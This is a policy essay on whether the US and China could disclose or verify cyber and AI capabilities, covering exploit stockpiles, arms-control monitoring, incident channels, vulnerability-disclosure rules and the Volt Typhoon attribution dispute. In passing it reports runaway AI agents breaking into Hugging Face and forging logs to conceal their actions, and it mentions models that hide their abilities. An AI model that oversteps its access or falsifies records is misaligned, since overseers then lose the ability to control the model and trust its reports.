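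That is an inference from the model, and it shouldn't be too reassuring, partly because how long an exploit works depends on the target as well as the flaw. Browser makers can patch a flaw within days, but old water systems may never get the fix, so exploits against the most worrying targets could stay valuable the longest.

A government with expiring exploits also has more reason to use them. In the example, the best threshold drops from 3 to 2. The government could use them for pre-positioning, since hackers who expect a patch next month can get into a system today and create a hidden account that will still work after the patch. Faster flaw-finding could therefore make both disclosure and pre-positioning more attractive.

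Disclosure would do the most damage to complicated operations. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev think this gave it low persistence, meaning a low chance of remaining usable over time. If an operation needs four flaws and each has an independent 90 percent chance of remaining usable for a year, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent.

### Openness that helps the inspector attack

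Disclosing a single exploit deprives its owner of only that exploit. An agreement to limit cyber weapons would require much more disclosure, because each side would want evidence that the other was not secretly building the weapons it had promised to give up.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms control agreement must meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Monitoring must reveal enough that a cheater would probably get caught, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

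They model a country that might secretly build a weapon while another monitors it. With the symbols simplified, the monitored country will keep its word if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλA − k

The right side is what it expects to gain by cheating, which is the advantage from the new weapon (A) multiplied by the chance that the secret effort succeeds within a given period (λ), minus its cost (k). The left side is what it expects to lose. R is the reward for keeping the agreement, which it forfeits if exposed. It is exposed if the effort succeeds and the new weapon becomes known, or if the effort fails but monitors detect it, with probability τ. The symbol δ discounts the future, as w does in the earlier model.

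If monitoring did the monitored country no harm, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by allowing closer inspection until the level of openness, τ, was high enough to deter cheating. But when each increase in τ also helps the monitoring country plan an attack, the monitored country can safely accept only a limited level of openness. If that limit is below the minimum needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible.

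The assumption that a successful weapon becomes known at once fits warships better than computer code, because a government can keep a new zero-day secret until it uses it, and often afterwards. Suppose a 40 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, and one in four secret efforts succeeds. Monitors would need to detect only 20 percent of failed warship efforts, since the successful ones would become known anyway, but 40 percent of all zero-day efforts. This calculation is not in the paper, but Coe and Vaynman do say that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military importance, because a warship is large and looks different from a civilian vessel.

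Inspections thorough enough to detect violations would probably expose the secrets themselves. To confirm that a Chinese hacking unit had no exploits for power grids, an American inspector would have to read the exploits it did have. American companies could then patch the flaws those exploits used, whereas inspecting a missile in its silo doesn't give the other country a way to disable it. The unit's computers would also hold stolen documents and details of hidden access to other networks.

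Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had good reason to believe this, since the United States was trying to organise his removal. The inspections never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003.

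Other scholars blame domestic politics for the scarcity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements largely because the other side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy them. The 1963 nuclear test ban supports parts of both arguments. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so inspectors would have had to visit sites, which would also have given them chances to spy. The treaty did not cover underground tests. But the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, not the result of a technical calculation.

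Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, thinks AI could make this problem worse. He considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare their largest AI training runs. Better analysis would help monitors spot an undeclared run, but it would also help them work out other secrets, such as how reliable a country's computers are, from harmless-looking records. The monitored country would then share less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and prompt demands for more access.

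His partial answer is "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the monitored country check what inspectors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. It would probably be even harder for a stockpile of exploits. Records of a data centre's computing can in principle show how much it was used without revealing what it produced, but it is difficult to show what an exploit does without revealing the flaw it uses.

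### Why cyber weapons fall into a "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspections riskier because inspectors will also see many things they didn't come to inspect.

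| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and aircraft: limits possible with intelligence gathering or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: the "dead zone" |

Governments have reached agreements on nuclear technology even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments let them in because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks, ships or the rest of the economy. To check for cyber weapons, inspectors would need similar access to computers that hold all kinds of military and commercial secrets.

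A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and demanded inspections, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching space rockets from large, well-known sites, so the United States could tell them apart by satellite. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites themselves were easy to classify as military or civilian in the 1960s, but by the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

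Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement covering any of the five technologies in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. This fits their theory, but five cases are few, and governments have had little reason to ban one of the five, motor vehicles. They also don't claim that technology is the only factor. Governments may have failed to limit cyber weapons partly because they wanted to keep them.

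AI makes the first of these difficulties worse. In an exchange for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Colin Kahl described a "double-distinguishability problem": software with military uses, such as hacking tools, is likely to sit on both military and civilian networks, and it is extremely hard for an observer to tell which military drones or satellites contain AI. If one drone is steered by an operator and an identical one by an AI model, an inspector would have to examine their software to tell them apart. That software might also reveal how to defeat the drones.

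AI models that find software flaws may have no separate military version for an inspector to look for. Mozilla used a model to fix flaws in its browser, and an intelligence agency could use the same model to break into that browser. An inspector couldn't tell from the model's existence how the agency was using it, and would have to read the agency's instructions to the model.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail for these reasons. They suggest that governments should try to limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because other countries can observe the effects of behaviour without inspecting a government's tools. Under a no-cyber-war pledge, for example, each side could keep its tools but could not use them on the protected targets. But the victim could respond only after the damage was done. Pre-positioning also has no visible effects, so this approach suits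 a ban on causing blackouts much better than a ban on planting hidden accounts.

### When governments show their secret weapons

Governments sometimes reveal secret weapons, because a weapon that the adversary doesn't know about cannot deter it. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) studied "clandestine capabilities", their term for those that depend on secrecy to work. Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War. They argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, governments are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could duplicate it by other means and if the adversary might be unable to counter it.

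Cyber capabilities rarely meet the condition about countermeasures, because a target that learns of one can usually block it quickly. A navy that learns its submarines are too noisy may need years to build quieter ones, but a power company that learns of a hidden account on its network can delete it within minutes. A software maker's patch can protect millions of computers at once. Old equipment that nobody can patch is an exception, although its owner could still disconnect it from the internet.

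The condition about duplication is easier to meet for some exploits. Browsers seem to have many undiscovered flaws, and Axelrod and Iliev point out that each new version adds more. A government with several ways into the same browser could reveal one and still use the others. But the capabilities that would impress an adversary most are often the hardest to replace. To gain access to the controls of a particular power grid, for example, hackers may have spent months learning how its network works.

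Revealing code may also help third parties. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the risk that a secret technology spreads once a government has revealed it. Copying a stealth aircraft requires factories and skilled engineers, but a criminal gang could copy an exploit in seconds and use it on anyone who had not yet patched the flaw.

James Holmes (2020), a naval strategist who reviewed Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, thinks governments have more choice than this suggests. He distinguishes a capability, which is the ability to do something, from the equipment used to do it. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away without telling them how the missile finds its target. He also thinks total secrecy can weaken a military, because crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it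 badly.

A country could demonstrate its hackers' skill without giving up an exploit. It could win public hacking competitions, publish flaws after the software's makers have fixed them, or let a company announce what its models can find. Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview may have had this effect unintentionally. Chinese officials learned from it that an American model could break into every major operating system and browser, though Anthropic kept many of the details secret. If those officials believed that the US government could use such a model, they had a new reason to expect effective retaliation for a cyberattack on the United States, even though no American agency had given up an exploit.

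Even a general display that doesn't identify a particular flaw has a drawback, because it warns everyone to improve their defences. Axelrod and Iliev note that the discovery of Stuxnet made the owners of critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere take attacks on industrial controls seriously. Anthropic's announcement came with a large programme to repair software, which has presumably fixed some flaws that intelligence agencies were using.

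Displays of capability can also mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view on deck, and looked invincible beside American ships that hid better missiles inside the hull. Hacking skill is even harder to judge from outside. A country that finds thousands of browser flaws may have no access to its rival's power grid, and the rival cannot easily tell whether it does. The rival might ignore a real threat, or respond to an imaginary one by breaking into more networks itself.

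A display of skill can therefore support deterrence but would do little for an agreement. If Washington promised to stay out of China's power grids, Beijing would already assume that American hackers could get in. It would want to know whether they had stayed out, and the most convincing evidence would be a full list of the networks they had entered.

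## What could each side disclose, and what would it keep secret?

Neither government is likely to reveal which networks it has entered, but each could disclose many other things with less risk. Current proposals mostly involve shared definitions, testing methods and warnings about AI incidents, and would leave both militaries' exploits and hidden access secret.

The table runs roughly from the least sensitive disclosure to the most sensitive.

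| Disclosure | What the rival would learn | What the discloser would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and doctrine | What the government counts as an attack, and when it says it would carry one out | Some useful ambiguity |
| Who may authorise an attack | Whether an attack must have come from the top | Deniability |
| Testing procedures | Which failures the testers look for | Clues to the failures they overlook |
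| Notice of exercises | When to expect unusual activity | Some surprise |
| Results of model safety tests | How well a model can hack, and how reliably it refuses | Secrecy about unreleased models |
| Warnings of AI-driven attacks | Who is attacking, and how somebody noticed | Methods of detection |
| Software flaws | A way into every unpatched system | The use of the flaw |
| Target lists, access and exploits | What the military would attack in a war, and how | Most of the capability |

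The amount of detail matters as much as the subject. If the Pentagon told Beijing that it tests its drones in fog, it would lose almost nothing. If it also disclosed how often the drones failed in those tests, Chinese commanders would know whether to wait for fog.

### Definitions, doctrine and authority

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum where the two countries would first agree on what they mean by AI risks and incidents. They would also share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Both military and civilian cybersecurity officials would take part. Godek and Elmgren model the forum on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks can last if meetings are regular, the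 subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

The two governments could define "AI incident" while revealing almost no secrets. They need a definition because they have promised each other a channel for such incidents without explaining whether a break-in by a hacker who uses an AI model would count.

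Doctrine is a little more sensitive, and the United States has already tried disclosing some of it. In April 2014 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration had briefed Chinese military leaders on the Pentagon's emerging doctrine for using cyberweapons, including against China. American officials hoped for a similar briefing in return but had not received one. A year later, a Chinese defence white paper said the country would speed up the development of its cyber force, which acknowledged that it had one. The Americans do not seem to have lost anything by going first, though they learned little from China in return.

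In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes a more modest exchange, in which the two governments would identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Naming a category such as "hospitals" reveals nothing a rival could not guess, unlike listing particular buildings. However, she makes these suggestions under the heading of misuse by non-state actors, so they might not apply to either country's military.

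The rules on who may authorise a cyberattack are mostly secret. President Obama's 2012 directive, which required presidential approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, became public only because Edward Snowden leaked it. Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified directive that made it easier to delegate the decision. So Chinese officials who find American code in a power grid can't tell whether the president approved it. American officials know even less about the Chinese rules.

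A government could disclose one sentence of such a directive, such as the rule on nuclear command systems that Perkovich and colleagues suggest. It could then no longer blame a subordinate, but it could still keep secret how the leader's orders reach the hackers. An enemy who knew that could use it to cut the leader off from them in a war.

### Testing methods, without the test questions

The most developed proposals concern how to test AI models before release. The official one is an exchange of testing practices that Bessent planned for Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times. Neither government has confirmed that it took place. A few days after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods and expectations for testing,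 and wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly.

Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, says the most about what to keep secret, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He wants the US and China to discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But he says the two countries should not tell each other how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge fed into models in fields such as biology.

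Laboratories could exchange descriptions of their tests and keep the working material secret. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, for example, it published the number of steps in the simulated attack and the success rate, which nobody can use to break into a system. Laboratories would withhold the simulated network itself, the exploits that worked, and any prompts that got past the model's refusals, since a collection of such prompts would also show people how to misuse the model.

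Military testing is harder to discuss. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence policy site, says that during the American operation against Iran this spring, a false intelligence report produced by AI almost led the United States into a war with China. Each government would therefore like to know how the other checks such reports before they reach a commander. Suppose the Pentagon disclosed that two analysts must compare every AI-generated warning with satellite images. Beijing could be more confident that a software error would not start a war, but it would also know that anyone trying to deceive the Americans would need to mislead the analysts checking those images. A general statement that people check the warnings would provide much of the reassurance with less risk.

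### Test results

Safety test results reveal more than the methods do, because a high score on a hacking test shows that a country has a powerful tool. For released models, many results are already public. American developers publish long documents about how their models performed, and Singer writes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. According to Tech Policy Press, a Chinese technical advisory committee has also published a realistic assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models.

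American researchers can often test Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because many of the best are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. An evaluation cited by Tech Policy Press found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to help make biological weapons. Chinese researchers cannot download Mythos Preview, so Beijing would probably learn more than Washington from an exchange of results on existing models, unless the United States shared only results that developers had already published.

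The most sensitive results are for models that outsiders have not seen. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, Washington worries about a future Chinese model with the hacking ability of Mythos. It would like to hear about such a model as early as possible. But either government would want to delay disclosing its next model if it planned to use it for espionage.

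### Notice of exercises and the Cold War record

During the Cold War, governments disclosed much about their forces' activities without giving up those forces. War on the Rocks uses this history to judge the US–China dialogue on AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, European and North American states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres, normally those with more than 25,000 troops, at least three weeks ahead. Successor agreements, most recently the Vienna Document of 2011, added yearly exchanges of information on armed forces.

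Tanks gathering near a border could mean an exercise or an invasion, and three weeks' notice of an exercise made the innocent explanation more believable. The rival could also check much of the notice by watching. If a government announced an exercise in one province and moved its troops to another, the rival could see that the notice was false. War on the Rocks argues that such departures from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning.

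Notices of cyber exercises would be easy to give but less informative. Suppose US Cyber Command told Beijing that it would practise defending American ports for a week in March. If Chinese analysts then saw a burst of unusual traffic from American military networks, they would have a harmless explanation for it. But they could not look inside the networks to confirm it, and American hackers could use the exercise as cover. Chinese hackers would also learn from the notice when American defenders would be busy, or unusually alert. Washington and Beijing could try this without a new forum, because a 2014 memorandum already provides for voluntary notice of major military activities.

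In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the work of their nuclear risk reduction centres, a Cold War measure agreed in 1987, to cyber crises. In October 2016 President Obama used the link between the centres to warn President Putin about Russian interference in the American election. The warning did not stop the interference, and Russia had not disclosed anything about its hackers.

War on the Rocks concludes that the US–China dialogue makes most sense as a confidence-building measure. It would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. A government can also easily leave such an arrangement. Russia stopped sharing the information required by the Vienna Document in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Negotiations can become an end in themselves and produce nothing practical.

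One way to judge a disclosure is by whether it would change how an official responds to finding an intruder. A promise that only the president can approve attacks on nuclear command would change that response, and notice that an exercise was under way might too. A shared list of AI risks would not affect it, although the two sides may need one before they can agree on anything else. The Center for a New American Security (2026) argues that exchanging views can help the two countries tell accidents with AI-enabled weapons from intended uses.

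Xiao is less sure that the two countries can get that far at present. In a paper responding to Sisson, she wrote that any confidence-building on AI requires moving beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. The best counterexample is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963 despite their deep distrust, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them both. But they had a narrower problem to solve and could see most of the weapons involved.

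### Can AI laboratories police themselves?

The American proposal that most directly concerns cyberattacks is for AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about attacks, as Reuters reported in early September. The White House declined to comment on the talks, and the AI commitments the two governments published after the September summit do not include the proposal.

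A more specific version was also circulating, which *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) attributes to Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Mundie's view of the problem appears in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*. He notes that the two countries have spent years stealing information from each other and planting malicious code, but each knew that if it took out the other's electricity grid, it could lose its own. A criminal gang with a powerful AI model has no grid to lose, so this kind of deterrence does not restrain it.

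A laboratory that catches someone using its model to attack a bank could tell other laboratories which internet addresses the hacker used, how the hacker disguised the requests and what the malicious code looked like. Without such a warning, the hacker could open an account with a competitor the same day. Anthropic issued a public warning of this kind in its 2025 report on the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, though it had already closed the accounts by then.

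A laboratory that warned a foreign competitor about hackers would also reveal how it had detected them. If the hackers worked for Beijing, a warning to a Chinese laboratory could help them avoid detection next time. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so American companies would have to assume that their warnings could reach Chinese spies. Chinese companies have similar reasons for suspicion, because Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos Preview. Laboratories on both sides are also unlikely to report their own governments' operations to a foreign competitor.

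American companies also want legal protection before they share such information among themselves. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) describes a bill that would give AI companies a safe harbour for exchanging information about AI-specific security risks. Uren considers it a sensible step towards limiting both China's progress in AI and the spread of powerful hacking tools. The aim of limiting China's progress suggests that the bill is far from a plan to share information with China.

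Commercial disputes also discourage disclosure. Washington wanted to raise distillation at the talks, in which a company trains a model on the output of a stronger one. In June, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic would look for distillation partly by studying suspicious accounts, much as it looks for hackers, and would not want to explain its methods to a company it suspects of copying its models.

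Accidents are the most promising subject for an exchange. In July, nearly 700 runaway agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. No government had ordered the break-in, so a prompt warning to Chinese laboratories about how the agents behaved would not have exposed an intelligence operation. The embarrassment to OpenAI would have been a much smaller obstacle.

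### What each government does with software flaws

The United States has rules for when government agencies should inform a software maker about a newly discovered flaw. China's rules cover when software makers should report such flaws to the government.

The American system is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in 2017. An agency that learns of a software flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a board that includes intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how useful the flaw would be for spying or attack. It then either tells the software's maker about the flaw or keeps it secret, and it reviews the secret flaws every year.

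The government does not publish how many flaws it keeps secret. According to an unclassified intelligence report, it disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had considered in earlier years. Without the number kept secret, outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small part. The charter also allows exceptions for flaws covered by a confidentiality agreement, such as one with a foreign partner or a private seller.

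China's rule, in effect since September 2021, requires a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to report it to the industry ministry within two days, often long before a patch is ready. Researchers may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not pass an unpublished flaw to other foreign organisations or individuals. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a component used in software worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not reported the flaw to it promptly.

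Beijing does not publish what its agencies do with these reports. In 2023 the researchers Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a path from the ministry's database to organisations connected with the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Chinese officials can say, surely correctly, that early reports help them protect Chinese networks. But the same reports would give hackers a steady supply of unfixed flaws, and China has no public counterpart to the American board that decides which flaws to keep secret.

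Neither system would work as a basis for mutual disclosure. When the American board decides to disclose a flaw, it tells the maker, and the resulting patch reaches Chinese users along with everyone else. Beijing would gain little from a separate copy of that notice. It would want the flaws the board keeps secret, but the board keeps them because they are useful against countries such as China.

The Chinese rule creates the opposite problem. If the US government warned a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its routers, the manufacturer would have to tell the ministry within two days. Chinese intelligence might then be able to use the flaw against router owners in other countries before the patch arrived. A Chinese researcher could legally report an unpublished flaw in an American product to its maker, but would break the rule by reporting it to CISA, the American cyber defence agency.

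The two governments could agree to report more security flaws directly to manufacturers, especially flaws that AI models find in hospital or power equipment. Each would have to give up some exploits, but neither would have to give the other a list. Each side would still benefit from its own reports if the other cheated, because every patch would protect its own hospitals too. The agreement could not show how many flaws each side had kept secret.

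Xiao proposes a narrower kind of notification, covering flaws in AI systems themselves. China's national vulnerability database recently described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a "backdoor", or hidden way in, and Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao mentions the case as an example of growing distrust. If companies expect a report to become a public accusation, they will have less reason to accept reports from the other country.

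Target lists, hidden access and working exploits are even more sensitive, because the rival could disable most of them as soon as it learned of them. Xiao, Singer and Godek and Elmgren do not ask either military to reveal any of these. Perkovich and colleagues come closest, proposing that each country list some of its own systems that the other must leave alone.

### How open do the two governments want to be?

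After the New York talks, Bessent said he wanted a way to report AI incidents because it was "very important" to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers, according to War on the Rocks. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), but it agreed to a channel at the summit later that week.

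Two days after the summit, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he was responding to calls to slow down or regulate AI, and that he compared those calls to hoaxes.

The two statements are compatible if Bessent meant incidents and Trump meant the technology itself. A government can warn a rival about a runaway AI agent without explaining how to build one. The statements conflict over test results and detection methods, which concern safety but also reveal how advanced a country's models are. American officials have not said publicly which statement would apply there. Trump's remark would give cautious officials a good reason to withhold anything they were unsure about sharing.

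China's public positions on military openness come mostly from nuclear diplomacy. In papers for conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has argued that transparency should be voluntary, suit each country's circumstances and leave no country less secure. Chinese officials have long maintained that openness about intentions matters more than about numbers. They readily explain China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but China has never published how many warheads it has. The United States published its total in 2024.

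China therefore tends to disclose its policies but keep its capabilities secret. Of the disclosures in the table, Beijing could accept definitions, doctrine and perhaps a rule on who may authorise an attack without departing from its usual position. Sharing test results for its best models would be a larger step. China has spoken mainly about the dangers of AI. A 2021 position paper on military uses warned of "strategic miscalculation", and in July 2026 Xi urged countries to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiao herself complains that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Americans to propose most of it.

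The two governments have different reasons for secrecy. Trump wants to protect a lead. China sees itself as weaker in nuclear weapons and cyber operations, and disclosing exactly what it has would expose the gaps. This leaves little room for the two sides to exchange information about their capabilities, whichever is ahead in a particular field.

Beijing may also want something other than information in return. Stan describes a report that Beijing hoped to reopen the question of American export controls on advanced chips at the September summit, though Bessent kept the controls out of the New York talks. Singer thinks Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety commitments. If he is right, disclosures will have to be worth making without such a trade, which favours those that give away little.

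### Are the talks a way to gather intelligence?

Some Americans support talks because the United States could learn more about China's AI. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an event in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility" into China's AI plans, successes and failures. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans want to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

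Singer wants the US government to prepare for the talks with AI companies, partly so that American delegates don't accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information. A delegation's questions can also reveal information. If American officials kept asking how Chinese laboratories detect a model that hides its abilities, the Chinese side could guess that American laboratories were having trouble detecting such models.

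Neither side seems to have learned much technical detail at the 2024 Geneva meeting. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss export controls. Diplomats are poorly placed to collect engineering secrets and have few to reveal. China's account also listed officials from its science and industry ministries, so the two delegations may have differed less than Singer suggests.

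Both countries also have better ways than talks to learn about each other's models. American researchers can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, and both governments have spies. Talks can give each side an idea of how the other's officials think, such as which incidents alarm them and who would have to approve a response. Confidence-building is supposed to provide this kind of intelligence, and a government that wants to avoid an accidental war benefits when its rival has it.

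Chu's second reason, finding weaknesses to exploit, is more damaging to the talks. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers already have few chances to meet, and need places to compare methods without risking later trouble over travel or their reputations. The exchange of testing methods depends more on these scientists than on the diplomats, and their employers will stop sending them if the other government treats them mainly as sources of intelligence.

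## Could either side prove that the other had broken an agreement?

Either government could sometimes satisfy itself that the other had broken a cyber pledge, but proving it to the accused government or to a third country would be much harder. The accuser would have to show who carried out the operation, on whose orders, and that the pledge forbade it. The best evidence on these points is often too secret to publish.

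### How investigators trace an intrusion

At the power company with the hidden account, investigators would start with technical traces, such as the intruder's login times, the internet addresses of the connections and any code left on the machines. These traces can show what the intruder did and link one break-in to another, for example if the same unusual program turns up at a shipping port.

Technical traces rarely show who carried out a cyberattack. The IP address it came from often belongs to a device that the hackers have taken over, such as a dentist's router. Hackers also copy each other's code. Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, found that an exploit previously attributed to a Chinese group was a copy of one from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA.

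Investigators also study an intruder's behaviour, including which organisations they target, what hours they work and whether they take any documents. This is often the best public evidence of purpose, because a spy normally takes documents, while someone preparing a blackout may need only passwords and a map of the network. DomainTools, a security company, treats attribution as a matter of degree. Behavioural evidence may let analysts group several intrusions together long before they can name a culprit. But careful hackers can disguise their habits, and others can imitate them.

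Intelligence from outside the victim's network, such as an intercepted message, an informant's report or data from the hackers' own computers, is usually the only way to learn who gave the order. Cisco Talos, a security research group, gives the example of Dutch intelligence agencies, which supplied their allies with information about the Russian group APT29 that private researchers could not have obtained. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that the Dutch had also hacked a security camera near the hackers' room. Publishing its pictures at the time would have alerted the Russians, who could then have disconnected it.

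Finally, political leaders decide whether to accuse the other side. They may stay silent to protect a source or an approaching summit, so the lack of an accusation does not show that a rival is keeping its word. Cisco Talos argues that because intelligence agencies rarely publish attributions, people can expect solid evidence when they do. That may persuade an ally, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust an attribution from the NSA.

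### What American agencies found

In May 2023, Microsoft publicly linked a hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Microsoft concluded with only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

By February 2024 the US government was more certain. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory issued with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The American agencies had "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment.

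The agencies based this judgment on the hackers' targets and behaviour. After stealing passwords, the hackers did very little except explore the network and return to maintain their access. At one organisation they probably copied the main password database from three servers over four years. They tried manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies also cited industry reports that the hackers explored networks without taking data out.

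Most of the break-ins the agencies observed were in office networks, so the hackers would have needed another step to interfere with pumps or switches. A few details could fit espionage, but spies have little use for control systems at many small utilities. The hackers also repeatedly stole passwords but no other data, which is hard to explain unless they wanted to come back.

The advisory contains much less evidence about who the hackers were than about how they worked. The agencies published methods, commands and file hashes (digital fingerprints that let others search for the same files). They published nothing comparable to show that an office in Beijing gave the orders.

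The activity continued after the advisory. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes an October report by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen. Since late 2023, the hackers had connected through chains of compromised routers and other devices, and could build a new chain in less than two minutes. Sessions averaged about four hours, so investigators who traced a connection to a router might find that the hackers had already abandoned it. Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims but cautioned that its observations were not a complete count. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who told Nextgov that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

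### China's claim that Volt Typhoon is a fabrication

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and its partners published three rebuttals in 2024. In April, *Volt Typhoon* (2024) argued that the group was more likely a criminal gang. CVERC searched VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious files, for 29 file samples that Microsoft and the Western agencies had published, and found 13. VirusTotal linked these to five internet addresses, all of which also appeared in a report on the ransomware gang Dark Power by the American security company ThreatMon. CVERC found the addresses hidden under a picture on the report's back cover.

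Shared addresses are weak evidence, since many unrelated programs may contact the same large hosting company. ThreatMon rejected the link. Its chief technology officer said the company had removed the addresses because they might be wrong, and denied CVERC's later claim that American intelligence had pressured it, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims about US interfering*. Trellix, another company whose work CVERC cited, said its research did not support the connection either.

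CVERC also alleged a financial motive. American officials testified about Volt Typhoon days before the deadline for the president's budget request, and Lumen had won a $110 million government contract a month before it published an earlier report on the hackers' network. These are reasons to check the officials' and Lumen's claims, but they do not show that the intrusions were invented. Companies that reported Volt Typhoon activity include Microsoft, Secureworks and Romania's Bitdefender.

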